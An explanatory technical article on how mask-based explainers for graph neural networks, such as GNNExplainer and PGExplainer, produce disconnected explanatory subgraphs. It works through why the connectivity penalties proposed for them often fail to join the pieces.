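# Disconnected explanations from perturbation methods for graph neural networks, and the penalties meant to connect them

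## How a mask becomes an explanation, and what it means for one to be connected

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A trained GNN can predict that a molecule causes mutations, but its output doesn't show why, so researchers have built programs called explainers that pick out the part of the input behind a particular prediction. Many explainers, called perturbation methods, alter or remove parts of the graph and measure how the prediction changes. They return a small selection of nodes and edges called the explanatory subgraph. This subgraph is often split into disconnected pieces, so several researchers have added penalties to their explainers to favour connected ones.

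Most perturbation methods use a mask, which gives each node, edge or feature a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it the model uses. The technique dates from 2019 and is still standard. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey from June, describes the "dominant formulation" of the problem as a search for the small subgraph most informative about the prediction, and gives edge masking as the algorithm for it. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, from September 2026, lists GNNExplainer, the original masking method, as one of the most popular explainers.

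### From a graph to a prediction

Each node starts with a vector of features. For an atom, this might be all zeros except for a 1 in the position for its element. An adjacency matrix stores the edges as a table, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else.

The network then passes messages along the edges. In each layer, it computes a message for every pair of joined nodes from their current vectors. Each node combines the messages from its neighbours, for instance by summing or averaging them, and uses the result to update its own vector. After one layer, a node's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two, it also reflects their neighbours. A GNN with L layers therefore gives each node information only from nodes up to L steps away. According to Bahi, most successful models have two to four layers.

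How a GNN uses the final node vectors depends on the task (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). In node classification, a small network takes each node's vector separately and outputs a class for that node. In graph classification, the label belongs to the whole graph, so the GNN first combines all the nodes' vectors into one by taking their mean, maximum or sum, a step called pooling, and then predicts the class from that vector.

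When a GNN labels a single target node, anything that influences the label has to reach the target along a chain of edges, so the part of the graph the model can use is connected from the start. *SliceGX* (2025), a paper on explaining GNNs layer by layer, notes that the neighbourhood of one node is always connected, while the combined neighbourhoods of several nodes may not be. When the GNN labels a whole graph, every node feeds the pooled vector directly, so two atoms at opposite ends of a molecule can both influence the label without needing a path between them.

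### GNNExplainer, step by step

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, in *GNNExplainer*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, start from a trained GNN, whose own weights stay fixed throughout, and one prediction. They look for a subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that carries as much information as possible about the predicted label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

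MI is mutual information, and H is entropy, the uncertainty in the model's output. Since the model is fixed, the first term on the right is constant, so maximizing the mutual information means minimizing the second term. The goal is to find the subgraph that, given to the model alone, leaves the least uncertainty about the label. A cap on the size of $G_S$ keeps the explanation small.

Nobody can solve this by trying every subgraph. A graph with 30 edges already has over a billion subsets of edges. Ying and colleagues therefore let each edge be partly present. Every edge gets a trainable number, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix. This is a soft mask; a hard mask has only zeros and ones. *PyG 2.0* (2025), the paper on a software library for GNNs, describes how such a mask works in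 practice: it reweighs the messages in every layer, so that an edge with weight 0.5 carries half its usual message. For the predicted label $\hat{y}$ the loss then comes down to

$$\min_{M}\; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat{y} \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X = X_S\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the trained GNN, $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the part of the graph it uses, $M$ holds the trainable numbers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ until the masked graph gives the original label a high probability.

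The second formula simplifies the first in two ways. First, it treats the presence of each edge as an independent random event, so neighbouring edges influence each other only through the model's response to the masked graph. Second, it replaces the average uncertainty over many random subgraphs with the uncertainty on one averaged subgraph. The mathematical justification for this replacement assumes convexity, which Ying and colleagues concede neural networks do not satisfy. They rely instead on experiments, in which the search often produced good explanations when the loss included some extra terms.

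Those extra terms have a simple job. A mask that keeps everything also keeps the prediction, so something has to push weights down. The size term adds up all the mask weights and charges for the total. The entropy term charges for indecision. For an edge with weight $m$ it equals

$$-m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m)$$

which is zero at 0 and at 1 and largest at 0.5. With natural logarithms an edge at 0.5 costs about 0.69 and an edge at 0.9 about 0.33, so the term drives the soft mask towards a hard one. Both terms are sums over single edges. Six edges that form a ring cost exactly as much as six edges scattered across the graph, provided that the weights are the same.

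GNNExplainer also learns a feature mask, a single list of feature dimensions that applies to every node in the explanation. Ying and colleagues replace a dropped feature with values drawn at random from those it takes in the data. Setting the feature to zero would be a poor test of its importance, because an important feature may already have a value near zero. If the prediction stays the same after the random replacement, the feature did not matter much.

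The last step is to remove the edges with low values from the soft mask. GNNExplainer does this because the mask gives every edge some weight, and a graph of two hundred edges with slightly different weights is hard to interpret. Many experiments keep only the top k edges, and the results are sensitive to k. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) examined this choice on BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph that Ying and colleagues built by attaching 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a triangular roof) to a random network of 300 nodes and adding some random edges as noise. The GNN has to predict whether each node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or not in one. A planted subgraph that determines the label, such as the house, is called a motif. With six edges kept, the number in a house, GNNExplainer recovered on average 65% of the motif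 for nodes at the top of a house. With twenty edges kept, it recovered 98%, but the subgraph was much larger.

Worse, the cut can change the prediction that the soft mask was optimised to preserve. When Himmelhuber and colleagues fed the trimmed subgraph back into the GNN, the predicted label changed in 19% of cases on BA-Shapes, and in 66% of cases for the top nodes with six edges kept. The soft mask had preserved the prediction partly through many low-weight edges, which the cut removed. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe a related weakness of soft masks, which they call "introduced evidence". Fractional weights change the input, so the model may respond to the unusual values as well as to the information they mask. Hard masks avoid this, but gradient descent cannot train them directly.

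### What PGExplainer changes

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train one network, PGExplainer, that predicts the edge weights for all instances. For each edge, it takes the GNN's vectors for the two end nodes and outputs a score. To explain a target node's label, it also takes the target's vector, since an edge may matter for one node and not for another.

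PGExplainer uses the same mutual information objective and keeps the size and entropy terms and the assumption that edges are independent. Luo and colleagues drop the feature mask, arguing that existing work on feature selection for other neural networks covers it. During training, PGExplainer turns the scores into random edge weights between 0 and 1. The temperature setting controls how close these weights come to 0 or 1. A low temperature gives an almost hard mask but can hinder training by gradient descent. Luo and colleagues found that relatively high temperatures worked well, so the mask stays soft during training. The explanation consists of the top-ranked edges.

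Once trained, the network explains a new graph in one pass. Luo and colleagues measured it at up to 108 times the speed of GNNExplainer, excluding the time to train PGExplainer. Trimming the mask to a subgraph remains a problem. When Himmelhuber and colleagues tested PGExplainer on BA-Shapes, 18% of its trimmed subgraphs changed the label, hardly better than GNNExplainer.

### Connected, and in pieces

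An explanatory subgraph is connected if a path runs between every two of its nodes over edges that belong to the subgraph. If it is not connected, it splits into pieces, each of them connected in itself and none of them joined to another. (Graph theorists call a piece a connected component.)

In a graph with six nodes, A, B and C form a triangle, a chain leads from C through D to E, and one more edge joins E to F. If an explainer keeps only the triangle and the edge EF, the explanation has two pieces, one with A, B and C and the other with E and F. C and E are only two steps apart in the full graph, but that path doesn't connect the pieces because the explainer dropped its edges, CD and DE. Restoring both edges would leave one piece, while restoring only CD would still leave two.

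The number of pieces in a soft mask isn't defined until a threshold is applied. Say the triangle's edges have weight 0.9, EF has 0.8, and CD and DE have 0.4 each. A threshold of 0.5 leaves two pieces, and a threshold of 0.3 leaves one. So a claim that a method gives connected explanations depends on both the mask and the threshold.

Whether an explanation is connected also depends on whether the mask selects nodes or edges. With a node mask, the explanation is the induced subgraph, which contains the selected nodes and every original edge between them. In the example, a node mask that keeps everything but D gives the same two pieces as before, and adding D is enough to join them. An edge mask gives an explanation made up of the selected edges and their endpoints. The two kinds of mask can therefore give different results for the same nodes. An edge mask that keeps BC and DE leaves two pieces,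 although C and D are neighbours in the graph, while a node mask that keeps B, C, D and E leaves one.

An edge-mask explanation excludes nodes with no kept edge, because each would otherwise count as a separate piece. These nodes stay in the GNN's input, though, because the edge mask multiplies only the adjacency matrix. The network still computes a vector for each isolated node and, in graph classification, pools it with the others.

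Connectedness applies to features only indirectly, through the nodes that have them. GNNExplainer's feature mask might keep "is oxygen" and drop "is carbon", but these features are columns of a table, with no edges between them. In a nitro group, one nitrogen atom binds two oxygen atoms that are not bonded to each other, so the nodes with the feature "is oxygen" form two separate pieces even though they belong to a single chemical group.

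### The disagreement, and three questions

Ying and colleagues argued that in node classification, an edge with no route to the target node cannot influence the prediction, so the optimisation will not select it and the explanation "tends to be a small connected subgraph". They knew that this argument fails for graph classification because of pooling. For that task, they suggested keeping only the largest connected piece after optimisation in fields such as chemistry, where the explanation should be a functional group.

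Luo and colleagues wrote that people expect the decisive motif to be connected in many real applications, and that GNNExplainer has no explicit constraint to ensure this. They proposed an additional term for PGExplainer that rewards keeping edges that share a node. They called it a connectivity constraint, but it is a penalty that discourages disconnected selections without forbidding them. A strict constraint would let a method return only connected subgraphs, and *SliceGX* includes connectedness in its definition of an explanation.

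The case for connected explanations involves several questions, which the literature often conflates. One is whether the penalty succeeds in producing an explanation that is all in one piece. A computer can check this from the explanatory subgraph alone, by starting at any node and testing whether it can reach all the others.

The shape of the subgraph does not show whether a connected explanation is more faithful, meaning truer to what the model used. Luo and colleagues themselves show a mutagenic molecule on which PGExplainer marks two nitro groups, and they count this as a success over GNNExplainer, which found only part of one. The bonds of the two groups do not touch, so keeping only the largest connected piece would discard half of what they regard as the right answer. One test of faithfulness is to feed the subgraph back into the GNN, as Himmelhuber and colleagues did. Comparing the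 subgraph with a planted motif is more common but less direct, since the GNN may not use the whole motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the triangle or the square of the house motif alone was often enough for the correct prediction. Bahi regards telling a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one as an unsolved problem.

Authors tend to assume that people understand connected explanations better. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* describes the subgraphs of SubgraphX, a method that searches over whole subgraphs instead of weighing single edges, as "more human-intelligible" than those of other perturbation methods, but presents no experiment with readers alongside the claim. Five years later, the first design principle of *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a mask-based explainer for models that fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs, is to encourage connectivity "for better interpretability".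 The assumption is reasonable, but testing it would require showing readers, for instance chemists, a connected and a scattered explanation of the same prediction and scoring what they can do with each.

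## Why masks select separate pieces

GNNExplainer's loss combines a prediction term with penalties on size and entropy, and neither penalty depends on where an edge lies in the graph. PGExplainer's loss had the same kinds of terms in the main experiments of Luo and colleagues, who left out their optional connectivity term to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair. Only the prediction term can therefore favour a connected explanation, and whether it does depends on how the GNN responds to a partly masked graph.

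Masks' tendency to select separate pieces is strong in some settings and absent in others. Published theorems explain part of the difference, and the rest follows from the loss function by simple reasoning that the papers mostly leave out.

### Edges as independent coin tosses

Luo and colleagues model the explanation as a Gilbert random graph, in which a separate coin toss decides whether each edge is in or out. The probability of a whole subgraph is then a product over its edges:

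$$P(G)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}}P(e_{ij})$$

Ying and colleagues make the same assumption for GNNExplainer, so a mask needs only one number per edge.

Because the mask keeps or drops each edge independently, it can't express "both or neither". If one edge survives with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, exactly one of them survives with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. This is zero only when both edges are certain to stay or both are certain to go. The problem grows with the length of a route. Five edges that each survive with probability 0.9 all survive with probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. If those edges form the only path between two parts of an explanation, the path is broken in about 41% of random draws.

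This arithmetic doesn't split the final explanation on its own, because a cut at 0.5 would keep all five edges. An independent mask can also represent any single connected subgraph, by giving its edges a weight of 1 and all others 0. But problems arise when two subgraphs would serve equally well. Suppose messages can get from A to B through either C or D. Either route alone would be a good explanation, but a mask that weights both routes equally might give all four edges a weight of 0.5. A random draw from that mask then misses both complete routes 56% of the time. If the explainer instead keeps the top two edges, tiny differences in weight decide which of six possible pairs it keeps. Two of the pairs are complete routes, two share a node but don't connect A to B, and two (AC with DB, and AD with CB) are separate pieces.

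Ying and colleagues mention tasks where an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle with it, and conclude that adding up individual contributions can't capture such an effect. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) measured joint effects by calculating how much a group of nodes adds to a GNN's score beyond what its smaller subgroups add. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the six ring atoms together had the largest positive effect. GNNExplainer can still find such a ring because the GNN processes the whole masked graph at once, but the mask has no parameter for the ring as a unit.

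PGExplainer's edge choices are a little more coordinated than separate coin tosses would be. It scores each edge from node vectors that already contain information about the surroundings, so neighbouring edges will often get similar scores. This coordination doesn't extend past the GNN's range. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, prove that for a GNN with $\ell$ layers, PGExplainer's decision on a node depends only on the part of the graph within $\ell$ steps of it. They also apply this limit to graphs with several motifs.

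### When GNNExplainer acts like a score for each edge

GNNExplainer often comes close to evaluating each edge separately. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) compares its masks with edge gradients. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the GNN's score for the predicted class changes as that edge's weight increases. The paper shows that, for a single edge and two classes, the mutual information is highest at weight 1 if the gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and at weight 0 if the gradient is negative throughout. For a GNN with one linear layer, the best explanation consists of exactly the edges that contribute positively.

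The two penalties do little to change this. According to He and colleagues, the size penalty pushes every weight down with the same constant force. The entropy penalty has no effect on average at the start, when the weights average 0.5. After the first step, it speeds each weight towards 0 or 1, depending on which way that step moved it.

They tested the idea with a deliberately crude explainer that gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is positive and a 0 otherwise. In the first test, a one-layer GNN predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, in graphs of 2,000 mostly grey nodes. The crude masks matched GNNExplainer's almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical up to scale. In the second test, a four-layer GNN predicted how far a node was from the nearest infected node, and the similarity was 0.85.

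He and colleagues also checked how often the sign condition holds on real datasets by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but nearly all did in graph classification. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to graph classification, although the masks there still resembled the crude ones. He and colleagues suggest that the size and entropy penalties help explain this resemblance. They acknowledge that their analysis looks at edges one at a time and may miss dependencies that arise when GNNExplainer optimizes all edges together.

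The result from He and colleagues bears directly on separate pieces, though they don't discuss them. A rule that checks the sign of one number per edge keeps every edge that helps, wherever it is in the graph. The graph's layout matters only because it affects the gradients, and the gradient for an edge far from the target depends on the edges in between.

### Can a disconnected edge survive?

For node classification, Ying and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer won't select an edge with no route to the target, which suggests that its explanations should be connected rather than in separate pieces. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, also expected small connected explanations, partly because of the size and entropy penalties.

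For a hard mask, the claim has a short proof that neither paper gives. Suppose the best hard mask keeps a piece that doesn't contain the target. No message can get from that piece to the target, so deleting it would leave the prediction unchanged and lower the size penalty, which contradicts the assumption that the mask was the best. The proof depends on a penalty for every edge. If an explainer has to return exactly ten edges and only six of them affect the prediction, the other four can come from anywhere in the graph.

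GNNExplainer, however, trains a soft mask, and the sigmoid function never outputs exactly zero. During optimization, every edge that had a route to the target therefore keeps one, even if the weights along it are small, and the explanation loses edges only afterwards. In a hypothetical example, a two-layer GNN labels a target node, and all the evidence for the label is two steps away. The far edge, next to the evidence, has a mask weight of 0.9, and the bridge, which joins the far edge to the target, has a weight of 0.4.

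If the GNN is linear, the message arrives at $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ of its full strength. If it would raise the score by 10 at full strength, it now raises it by 3.6, which still gives a probability of 0.97 when there are two classes and no other evidence. A threshold of 0.5 then keeps the far edge but drops the bridge, so the probability falls to 0.5 and the explanation contains an edge with no route to the target. Lost bridges could be one reason trimming changed some of the labels in Himmelhuber and colleagues' tests.

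A bridge can end up with a lower weight than the edge whose message it carries in at least two ways. First, the node between the two edges may hold evidence against the label. The bridge carries that evidence too, so raising its weight helps the prediction less. Second, the message may reach the target by several routes. Suppose the evidence is at node R, whose only neighbour is S, and three separate two-edge routes lead from S to the target. Everything from R passes through the edge RS, while each route carries a third of it. In a three-layer linear GNN with equal weights, the prediction term therefore pushes RS up three times as strongly as any route edge. If it pushes RS up with 0.012 and each route edge with 0.004, while the size penalty pushes every edge down with 0.005, the first step raises RS and lowers all six route edges. The entropy penalty then accelerates both changes, as He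 and colleagues' analysis predicts.

As the routes close, RS loses its influence on the prediction, and by Ying and colleagues' argument it should drop out of the explanation. The entropy charge can prevent that. He and colleagues give the default settings of the PyG software library as a size charge of 0.005 per edge and an entropy weight of 1, averaged over all edges. Suppose that RS has reached a weight of 0.9 in a neighbourhood of 20 edges and that it no longer affects the prediction at all. The size charge pushes it down with a force of 0.005. The entropy charge pushes it up with

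$$\frac{1}{20}\log\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}\approx 0.11,$$

which is over twenty times as strong. The weight of RS therefore keeps rising towards 1. So even in node classification, the setting where the case for connected explanations is best, the usual loss can hold on to an edge that does nothing. These calculations show that it can happen, and say nothing about how often it does.

### Pooling removes the need for a path

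In graph classification, evidence doesn't have to reach a target node, because the GNN pools all the node vectors. Muschalik and colleagues' work on interactions lets us state the consequences exactly.

They hide a node by replacing its features with the average over the graph, and leave all the edges in place. Let $\nu(T)$ be the GNN's score for the predicted class when only the nodes in the set $T$ show their own features. The interaction between two nodes $a$ and $b$ is

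$$m(\{a,b\})=\nu(\{a,b\})-\nu(\{a\})-\nu(\{b\})+\nu(\varnothing).$$

If it is zero, the two nodes together add exactly the sum of what each adds to the score alone. For larger groups, a longer formula of the same kind subtracts the contributions of all smaller subgroups.

After $\ell$ layers, a node's vector depends only on the nodes within $\ell$ steps of it, which are called its receptive field. Muschalik and colleagues assume that the GNN's pooling operation (such as a sum or mean) and output layer are both linear, which they describe as a common design. The score is then a sum of terms that each depend on a single receptive field. They prove that a group of nodes therefore has an interaction of exactly zero unless some receptive field contains the whole group. Two nodes can share a receptive field only if they are at most $2\ell$ steps apart, so with a two-layer GNN, atoms more than four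 bonds apart don't interact. For one molecule with 30 atoms, this reduced the number of GNN evaluations needed for an exact calculation from about a billion to 7,693.

The consequence for masks is not in their paper, but it follows in one more step. Suppose that two distant regions of a molecule each raise the score and that the six bonds on the path between them have no effect on it. Keeping the path does not change the prediction term, but it adds $6 \times 0.005 = 0.03$ to the size penalty. The best hard mask therefore leaves the path out and has two pieces. Better optimization would not join them, because the disconnected explanation has the lowest loss.

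Muschalik and colleagues mask nodes, whereas GNNExplainer masks edges. They note that their method works with other masks as long as each node's vector still depends only on its receptive field. Edge masks meet that condition. More importantly, the zero applies to the score before the GNN turns it into a probability. Distant regions do affect each other in the loss. Once one region has brought the probability close to 1, a second can add very little, and the size penalty may remove it. This can leave the explanation incomplete, but it does not favor keeping a path between two regions that both survive.

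A non-linear output layer changes which atoms can interact. Muschalik and colleagues trained a two-layer GNN on molecules labelled for mutagenicity, once with a linear output layer and once with a small neural network in its place. The two versions were about equally accurate, but the second had interactions between atoms that no single receptive field contained. Such a GNN could in principle respond only when two distant groups are both present. Even then, it combines them after pooling, so the bonds between them play no special role.

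### When the best explanation is only a signal

Huang and colleagues locate a further cause in the principle that many explainers claim to follow. The graph information bottleneck says that a good explanation $G'$ should reveal as little as possible about the input graph $G$ and as much as possible about the label $Y$. With a cap on the expected number of edges, this means solving

$$\min_{G'}\; I(G,G')+\alpha H(Y\mid G').$$

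Here $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is again entropy, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Huang and colleagues note that the principle by design omits requirements such as connectivity, because these might bias the selection.

Their first theorem shows that this objective has solutions that explain nothing. It applies to "statistically degraded" tasks, in which some function $h$ assigns each graph a single label and, once $h(G)$ is known, the rest of the graph gives no more information about $Y$. Every task with a deterministic label meets this condition, and it always holds when $Y$ is the class that the GNN outputs.

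Huang and colleagues also give a task that fails it. The input is two fair coins, and the label copies the first coin with some fixed probability and the second coin otherwise. The chance of the label "heads" is 0 when both coins show tails, 1 when both show heads, and in between when they differ. A function with only two possible values can't distinguish these three cases.

For degraded tasks, the theorem states that some optimal explanation depends on the graph only through its label $h(G)$. The proof starts with any optimal explanation and builds a replacement that the explainer draws at random using only the label. Among graphs with a given label, the replacement has the same distribution as the original. It predicts $Y$ just as well, because $Y$ depends on the graph only through $h(G)$, and it carries no more information about the graph. Its total is therefore at least as good, so it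 is optimal too. The same inequalities imply a stronger result, which the theorem doesn't state. Under this objective, an explanation that carries any information about the graph beyond its label can't be optimal, because the replacement would have a better total.

This proof does not fully cover real explainers, because an explanation is supposed to be a subgraph of the input, and the proof does not ensure that the replacement's edges occur in that graph. The problem can arise even when they do, as an invented dataset shows. All its molecules share the same backbone, and half are mutagenic. Each mutagenic molecule has one nitro group in one of eight equally likely positions. One explainer returns the nitro group if there is one, and otherwise nothing. A second returns two bonds from opposite ends of the backbone for every mutagenic molecule, and otherwise nothing.

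Both outputs determine the label, so $H(Y\mid G')$ is zero for each. The second explainer's output contains only the label, which is 1 bit of information. The first explainer's output also contains the position of the nitro group, which adds 3 bits for half of the molecules and brings the total to 2.5 bits. The two scattered bonds therefore score better under the objective, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Huang and colleagues warn of this situation when they write that an optimal explanation "may consist of a few disconnected edges". The theorem doesn't concern shape, so a signal could also be a connected piece of the backbone, which would be equally useless as an explanation.

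Their remedy is to test the explanation on the GNN itself, which they call $f$:

$$\min_{G'}\; I(G,G')+\alpha\, CE\big(Y,f(G')\big).$$

The cross-entropy $CE$ is high when the GNN, given only the explanation, assigns a low probability to the correct label, so encoding the label in a way the GNN doesn't recognize no longer helps. In the invented dataset, suppose that the GNN is nearly certain of mutagenicity when it receives a nitro group and assigns mutagenicity a probability of 1/16 otherwise. Using the two backbone bonds as the explanation then adds 4 bits to $CE$ for each mutagenic molecule, or 2 bits on average across the dataset, and the nitro group has the lower total whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.75.

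GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already use a cross-entropy of this kind. Huang and colleagues point out that the inventors of the two programs introduced it as a convenient approximation to the original objective, not as a repair. We therefore learn little from the theorem about the separate pieces these programs return in practice. It matters more for GNNs that learn to classify and explain at the same time, because the classifier could learn to read the code. Huang and colleagues say that the flaw affects such models too and that their remedy is hard to extend to them.

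The remedy also depends on the GNN making sensible predictions for fragments, which may not have appeared in its training data. Muschalik and colleagues chose to hide features and leave the graph intact partly because GNNs trained on whole molecules perform poorly on isolated subgraphs. If a GNN labels some scattered set of bonds as mutagenic, the cross-entropy for that set will be low and the modified objective will allow it. Even if the GNN handles fragments well, the modified objective has no term for paths, so two distant groups that both support the label can remain in separate pieces.

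## What the connectivity penalties compute

The number of pieces in an explanation is hard to minimize by gradient descent because it is a whole number. It stays the same while a mask weight falls from 0.9 to 0.6, then jumps when the weight crosses the threshold, so it provides no useful gradient. Connectivity penalties therefore measure a smoother quantity that tends to be low when a selection is connected.

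One quantity these penalties compute is agreement between neighbours, which explainers for text and images used before graph explainers did. When a model selects the words in a review that justify its rating, a contiguity term penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. For image masks, a total-variation term sums the differences between neighbouring pixels' weights, which favours smooth patches over speckle. Neither term counts the phrases or patches.

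### PGExplainer's penalty on neighbouring edges

Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to edges. If the explanation includes edge $(i,j)$, they argue, it should also include edge $(i,k)$, which meets it at node $i$. For such a pair, with mask weights $a$ and $b$, their penalty is the cross-entropy

$$H(a,b)=(1-a)\log\frac{1}{1-b}+a\log\frac{1}{b}.$$

The second term is large when the first edge's weight is near 1 and the other edge's weight is near 0, and the first term is large in the opposite case. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.325 for two edges that both have weight 0.9 or both have weight 0.1, and 2.083 for an edge at 0.9 next to an edge at 0.1.

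The formula covers a single pair, so a penalty for the whole graph has to sum it over the pairs. For example, a path of eight nodes has seven edges, numbered here from left to right, and six pairs of adjacent edges, each counted once. Kept edges have weight 0.9 and the others 0.1.

| Edges kept | Pieces | Disagreeing pairs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1.95 |
| all | 1 | 0 | 1.95 |
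| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 5.47 |
| 1, 2, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 | 5.47 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 4 | 8.98 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 6 | 12.50 |

The penalty for any selection is 1.95 plus about 1.76 for each disagreeing pair, so it counts the boundaries between kept and dropped edges. It is high for scattered edges and often lower for one piece than for two, because splitting a piece in the middle of a graph creates new boundaries. But selecting edges 1, 2, 6 and 7 creates only two boundaries, as does selecting the single piece made of edges 2 to 5, so both selections get the same penalty.

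The connectivity penalty also does little to help close a gap. Suppose an explanation contains edges 1, 2, 6 and 7. Adding edge 3 moves a boundary one step to the right but leaves the penalty at 5.47, and adding edge 4 does the same. The penalty falls to 1.95 only when edge 5 closes the gap, and by then the size penalty has increased with each of the three added edges. Removing edges 6 and 7 instead lowers the connectivity penalty to 3.71 and also lowers the size penalty. An explainer can therefore produce a connected explanation by deleting one of the two pieces, which may contain evidence that the GNN used.

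On its own, the penalty is lowest when the mask keeps everything or nothing. The size term discourages keeping everything, and the prediction term discourages keeping nothing. What the mask finally keeps depends on the balance between these terms, so no setting of the penalty's coefficient guarantees an explanation that is both connected and small.

Nodes with many edges distort the count. A node with 20 edges contributes 190 pairs, while a node with two edges contributes one. Suppose two pieces could join through a 20-edge hub, and each piece ends in a node with one edge inside the piece and one edge to the hub. If the mask keeps these two hub edges and drops the hub's other 18, there are 36 pairs with one edge kept and the other dropped. If it drops all 20, there are only two such pairs, one at the end of each piece. The penalty is about 60 lower when the explanation stays in two pieces.

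With soft weights, the cross-entropy of a disagreeing pair grows without limit as the weights approach 0 and 1. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the single piece made of edges 2 to 5 has a penalty of 9.34, while a mask with every edge at 0.5 has a penalty of only 4.16. The entropy penalty pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, but at the boundary of an explanation the connectivity penalty pushes the other way and blurs the boundary.

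The position of the blurred boundary can depend on which edge of a pair comes first in the formula, because cross-entropy is not symmetric. Suppose edge 3 lies between edge 2 at 0.9 and edge 4 at 0.1. If the left edge of each pair comes first, the total penalty for the two pairs is lowest when edge 3 has a weight of 0.38. If the right edge comes first, the best weight is 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would drop edge 3 in the first case and keep it in the second, even though the graph and the GNN are the same. Summing the penalty over both orders would remove this effect.

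*Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the PGExplainer paper, sets $a$ and $b$ in the formula to the underlying probabilities that the two edges are in the explanation. The 2020 version used the random edge weights that PGExplainer draws during training.

This change matters because the random weights lie much closer to 0.5 than the probabilities do. PGExplainer's settings lower the temperature from 5 to 2 during training. An edge with a probability of 0.9 has a median random weight of 0.61 at temperature 5 and 0.75 at temperature 2. With the median weights at temperature 5, the penalty for a disagreeing pair is only about 0.10 higher than for an agreeing one. With the probabilities, it is 1.76 higher. The same coefficient can therefore mean a much stronger penalty in the later version.

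### Yu and colleagues' ratio of inner to cut edges

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, select nodes instead of edges. They train a network to choose a subgraph and to predict the graph's label from it, so the choice of subgraph is part of the model. A node $i$ belongs to the subgraph with probability $p_i$. The matrix $S$ has one row per node, with $p_i$ in the first column and $1-p_i$, the probability of belonging to the rest of the graph, in the second. The connectivity loss is

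$$\mathcal{L}_{con}=\big\|\mathrm{Norm}(S^{T}AS)-I_2\big\|_F.$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $I_2$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix. Norm divides each row by its sum. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the four squared entries.

The product $S^TAS$ reduces the whole graph to a table of four numbers. Its first row contains

$$a_{11}=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,\qquad a_{12}=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,p_i(1-p_j).$$

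If every probability is 0 or 1, $a_{12}$ is the number of cut edges, which join the subgraph to the rest of the graph. $a_{11}$ is twice the number of inner edges, which join two nodes in the subgraph, because the sum counts each one from both ends. Dividing by the row sum turns these into shares, and the loss pushes the inner share towards 1 and the cut share towards 0. The second row does the same for the rest of the graph.

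With $c$ cut edges, $m$ inner edges in the subgraph and $m'$ edges inside the rest, the loss works out as

$$\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Big(\frac{c}{2m+c}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{c}{2m'+c}\Big)^2}.$$

On the eight-node path, selecting nodes 1, 2, 7 and 8 gives two edges inside the selection, two cut edges and three edges among the unselected nodes. The cut shares are 2/6 and 2/8, and the loss is 0.589. Selecting nodes 3 to 6 swaps the two shares and gives the same loss, even though this selection is connected and the first is in two pieces.

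The two selections tie because each is the other's complement, and swapping a subgraph with its complement only rearranges the four entries in the table. This holds for any graph, not just the path. The loss is therefore the same whether a connected subgraph or its disconnected remainder is selected. Only the other terms in the objective distinguish the two, because the network predicts the label from the selected subgraph alone.

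The loss closely resembles the normalized cut, a standard measure for dividing a graph into two clusters, and similarly favors balanced divisions. Nodes 1 to 4 score 0.286, because cutting one edge separates two equal halves. Nodes 4 and 5 alone score 0.762, which is worse than the score for nodes 1, 2, 7 and 8, even though nodes 4 and 5 are connected and the other selection is in two pieces. A small motif in the middle of a graph, with many edges leading out of it, is a poor cluster by this measure even if it determines the label.

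Yu and colleagues introduced the loss partly to stabilise training. At the start, a network may give every node nearly equal probabilities of being in or out of the subgraph. It may then include every node or exclude every node, or the vector that represents the subgraph may contain a lot of information from irrelevant nodes. They also wanted the model to make better use of the graph's structure, because $S$ selects nodes one at a time.

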